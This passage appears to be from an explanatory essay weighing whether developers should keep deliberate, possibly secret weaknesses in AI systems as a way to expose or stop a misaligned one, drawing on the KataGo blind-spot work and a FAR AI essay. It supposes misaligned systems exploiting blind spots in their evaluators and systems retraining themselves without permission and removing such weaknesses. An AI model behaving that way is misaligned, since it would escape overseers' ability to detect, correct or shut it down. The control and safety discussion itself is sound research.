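The best argument for leaving some weaknesses in place is that alignment might fail, and a misaligned system with no exploitable weaknesses would be very hard to stop or expose. The commenter who wanted to test systems for secrets therefore imagined making systems robust in most situations but leaving a few weaknesses, preferably secret ones. The Go researchers had to search for a blind spot, but a developer who had left one in place would already know of it in an emergency.

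Gleave added that cryptography might make a planted weakness practically impossible to find for anyone who did not know how the developer built it. He also thought a vulnerable system could be acceptable if it was used to help build a safer successor and had no connection to outside networks, since outsiders would then have little opportunity to exploit it.

The argument for repairing every weakness is that people cannot control who exploits it. A capable system that serves people well would be an attractive target for hostile governments, criminals and misaligned AI systems. FAR AI worries in its essay that such a system, if exploitable, could not restrain these attackers. The same flaw could also appear in the helper systems, especially if the developer built them from the same original model. It would then weaken the process meant to prevent misalignment.

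A weakness the developer keeps on purpose may also disappear when people need it most. The commenter thought exploits would matter most once AI systems could retrain themselves without permission. By then, a system might remove the weakness, even by accident. Overall, the commenter guessed that the benefits of making systems robust outweigh the loss of these exploits.

If repairs remain as incomplete as KataGo's, they will do little to stop people from exploiting blind spots, but future repairs may be more successful. FAR AI's essay points to cryptography, where attackers and defenders were evenly matched for decades. The United States introduced an encryption standard in 1975 that attackers broke in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor from 2001 has withstood intense study. If AI robustness improved in the same way, repairs would protect well-behaved systems much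 better, but the argument for keeping a weakness would also be strongest, because people would lose a possible way to expose or stop a misaligned system.

The case for repair is much stronger for helpers, since a blind spot in an evaluator mainly benefits the system it is evaluating. For the main system, a developer can get part of the benefit of a weakness without leaving it in the public version. The developer can first use the weakness to look for hidden misbehaviour, then repair the public version and keep an unrepaired copy offline for study. That copy would not help stop the repaired system in an emergency. For that, the developer would need limits on what the system can access and a reliable way to shut it down, neither of which depends on the system making a mistake.
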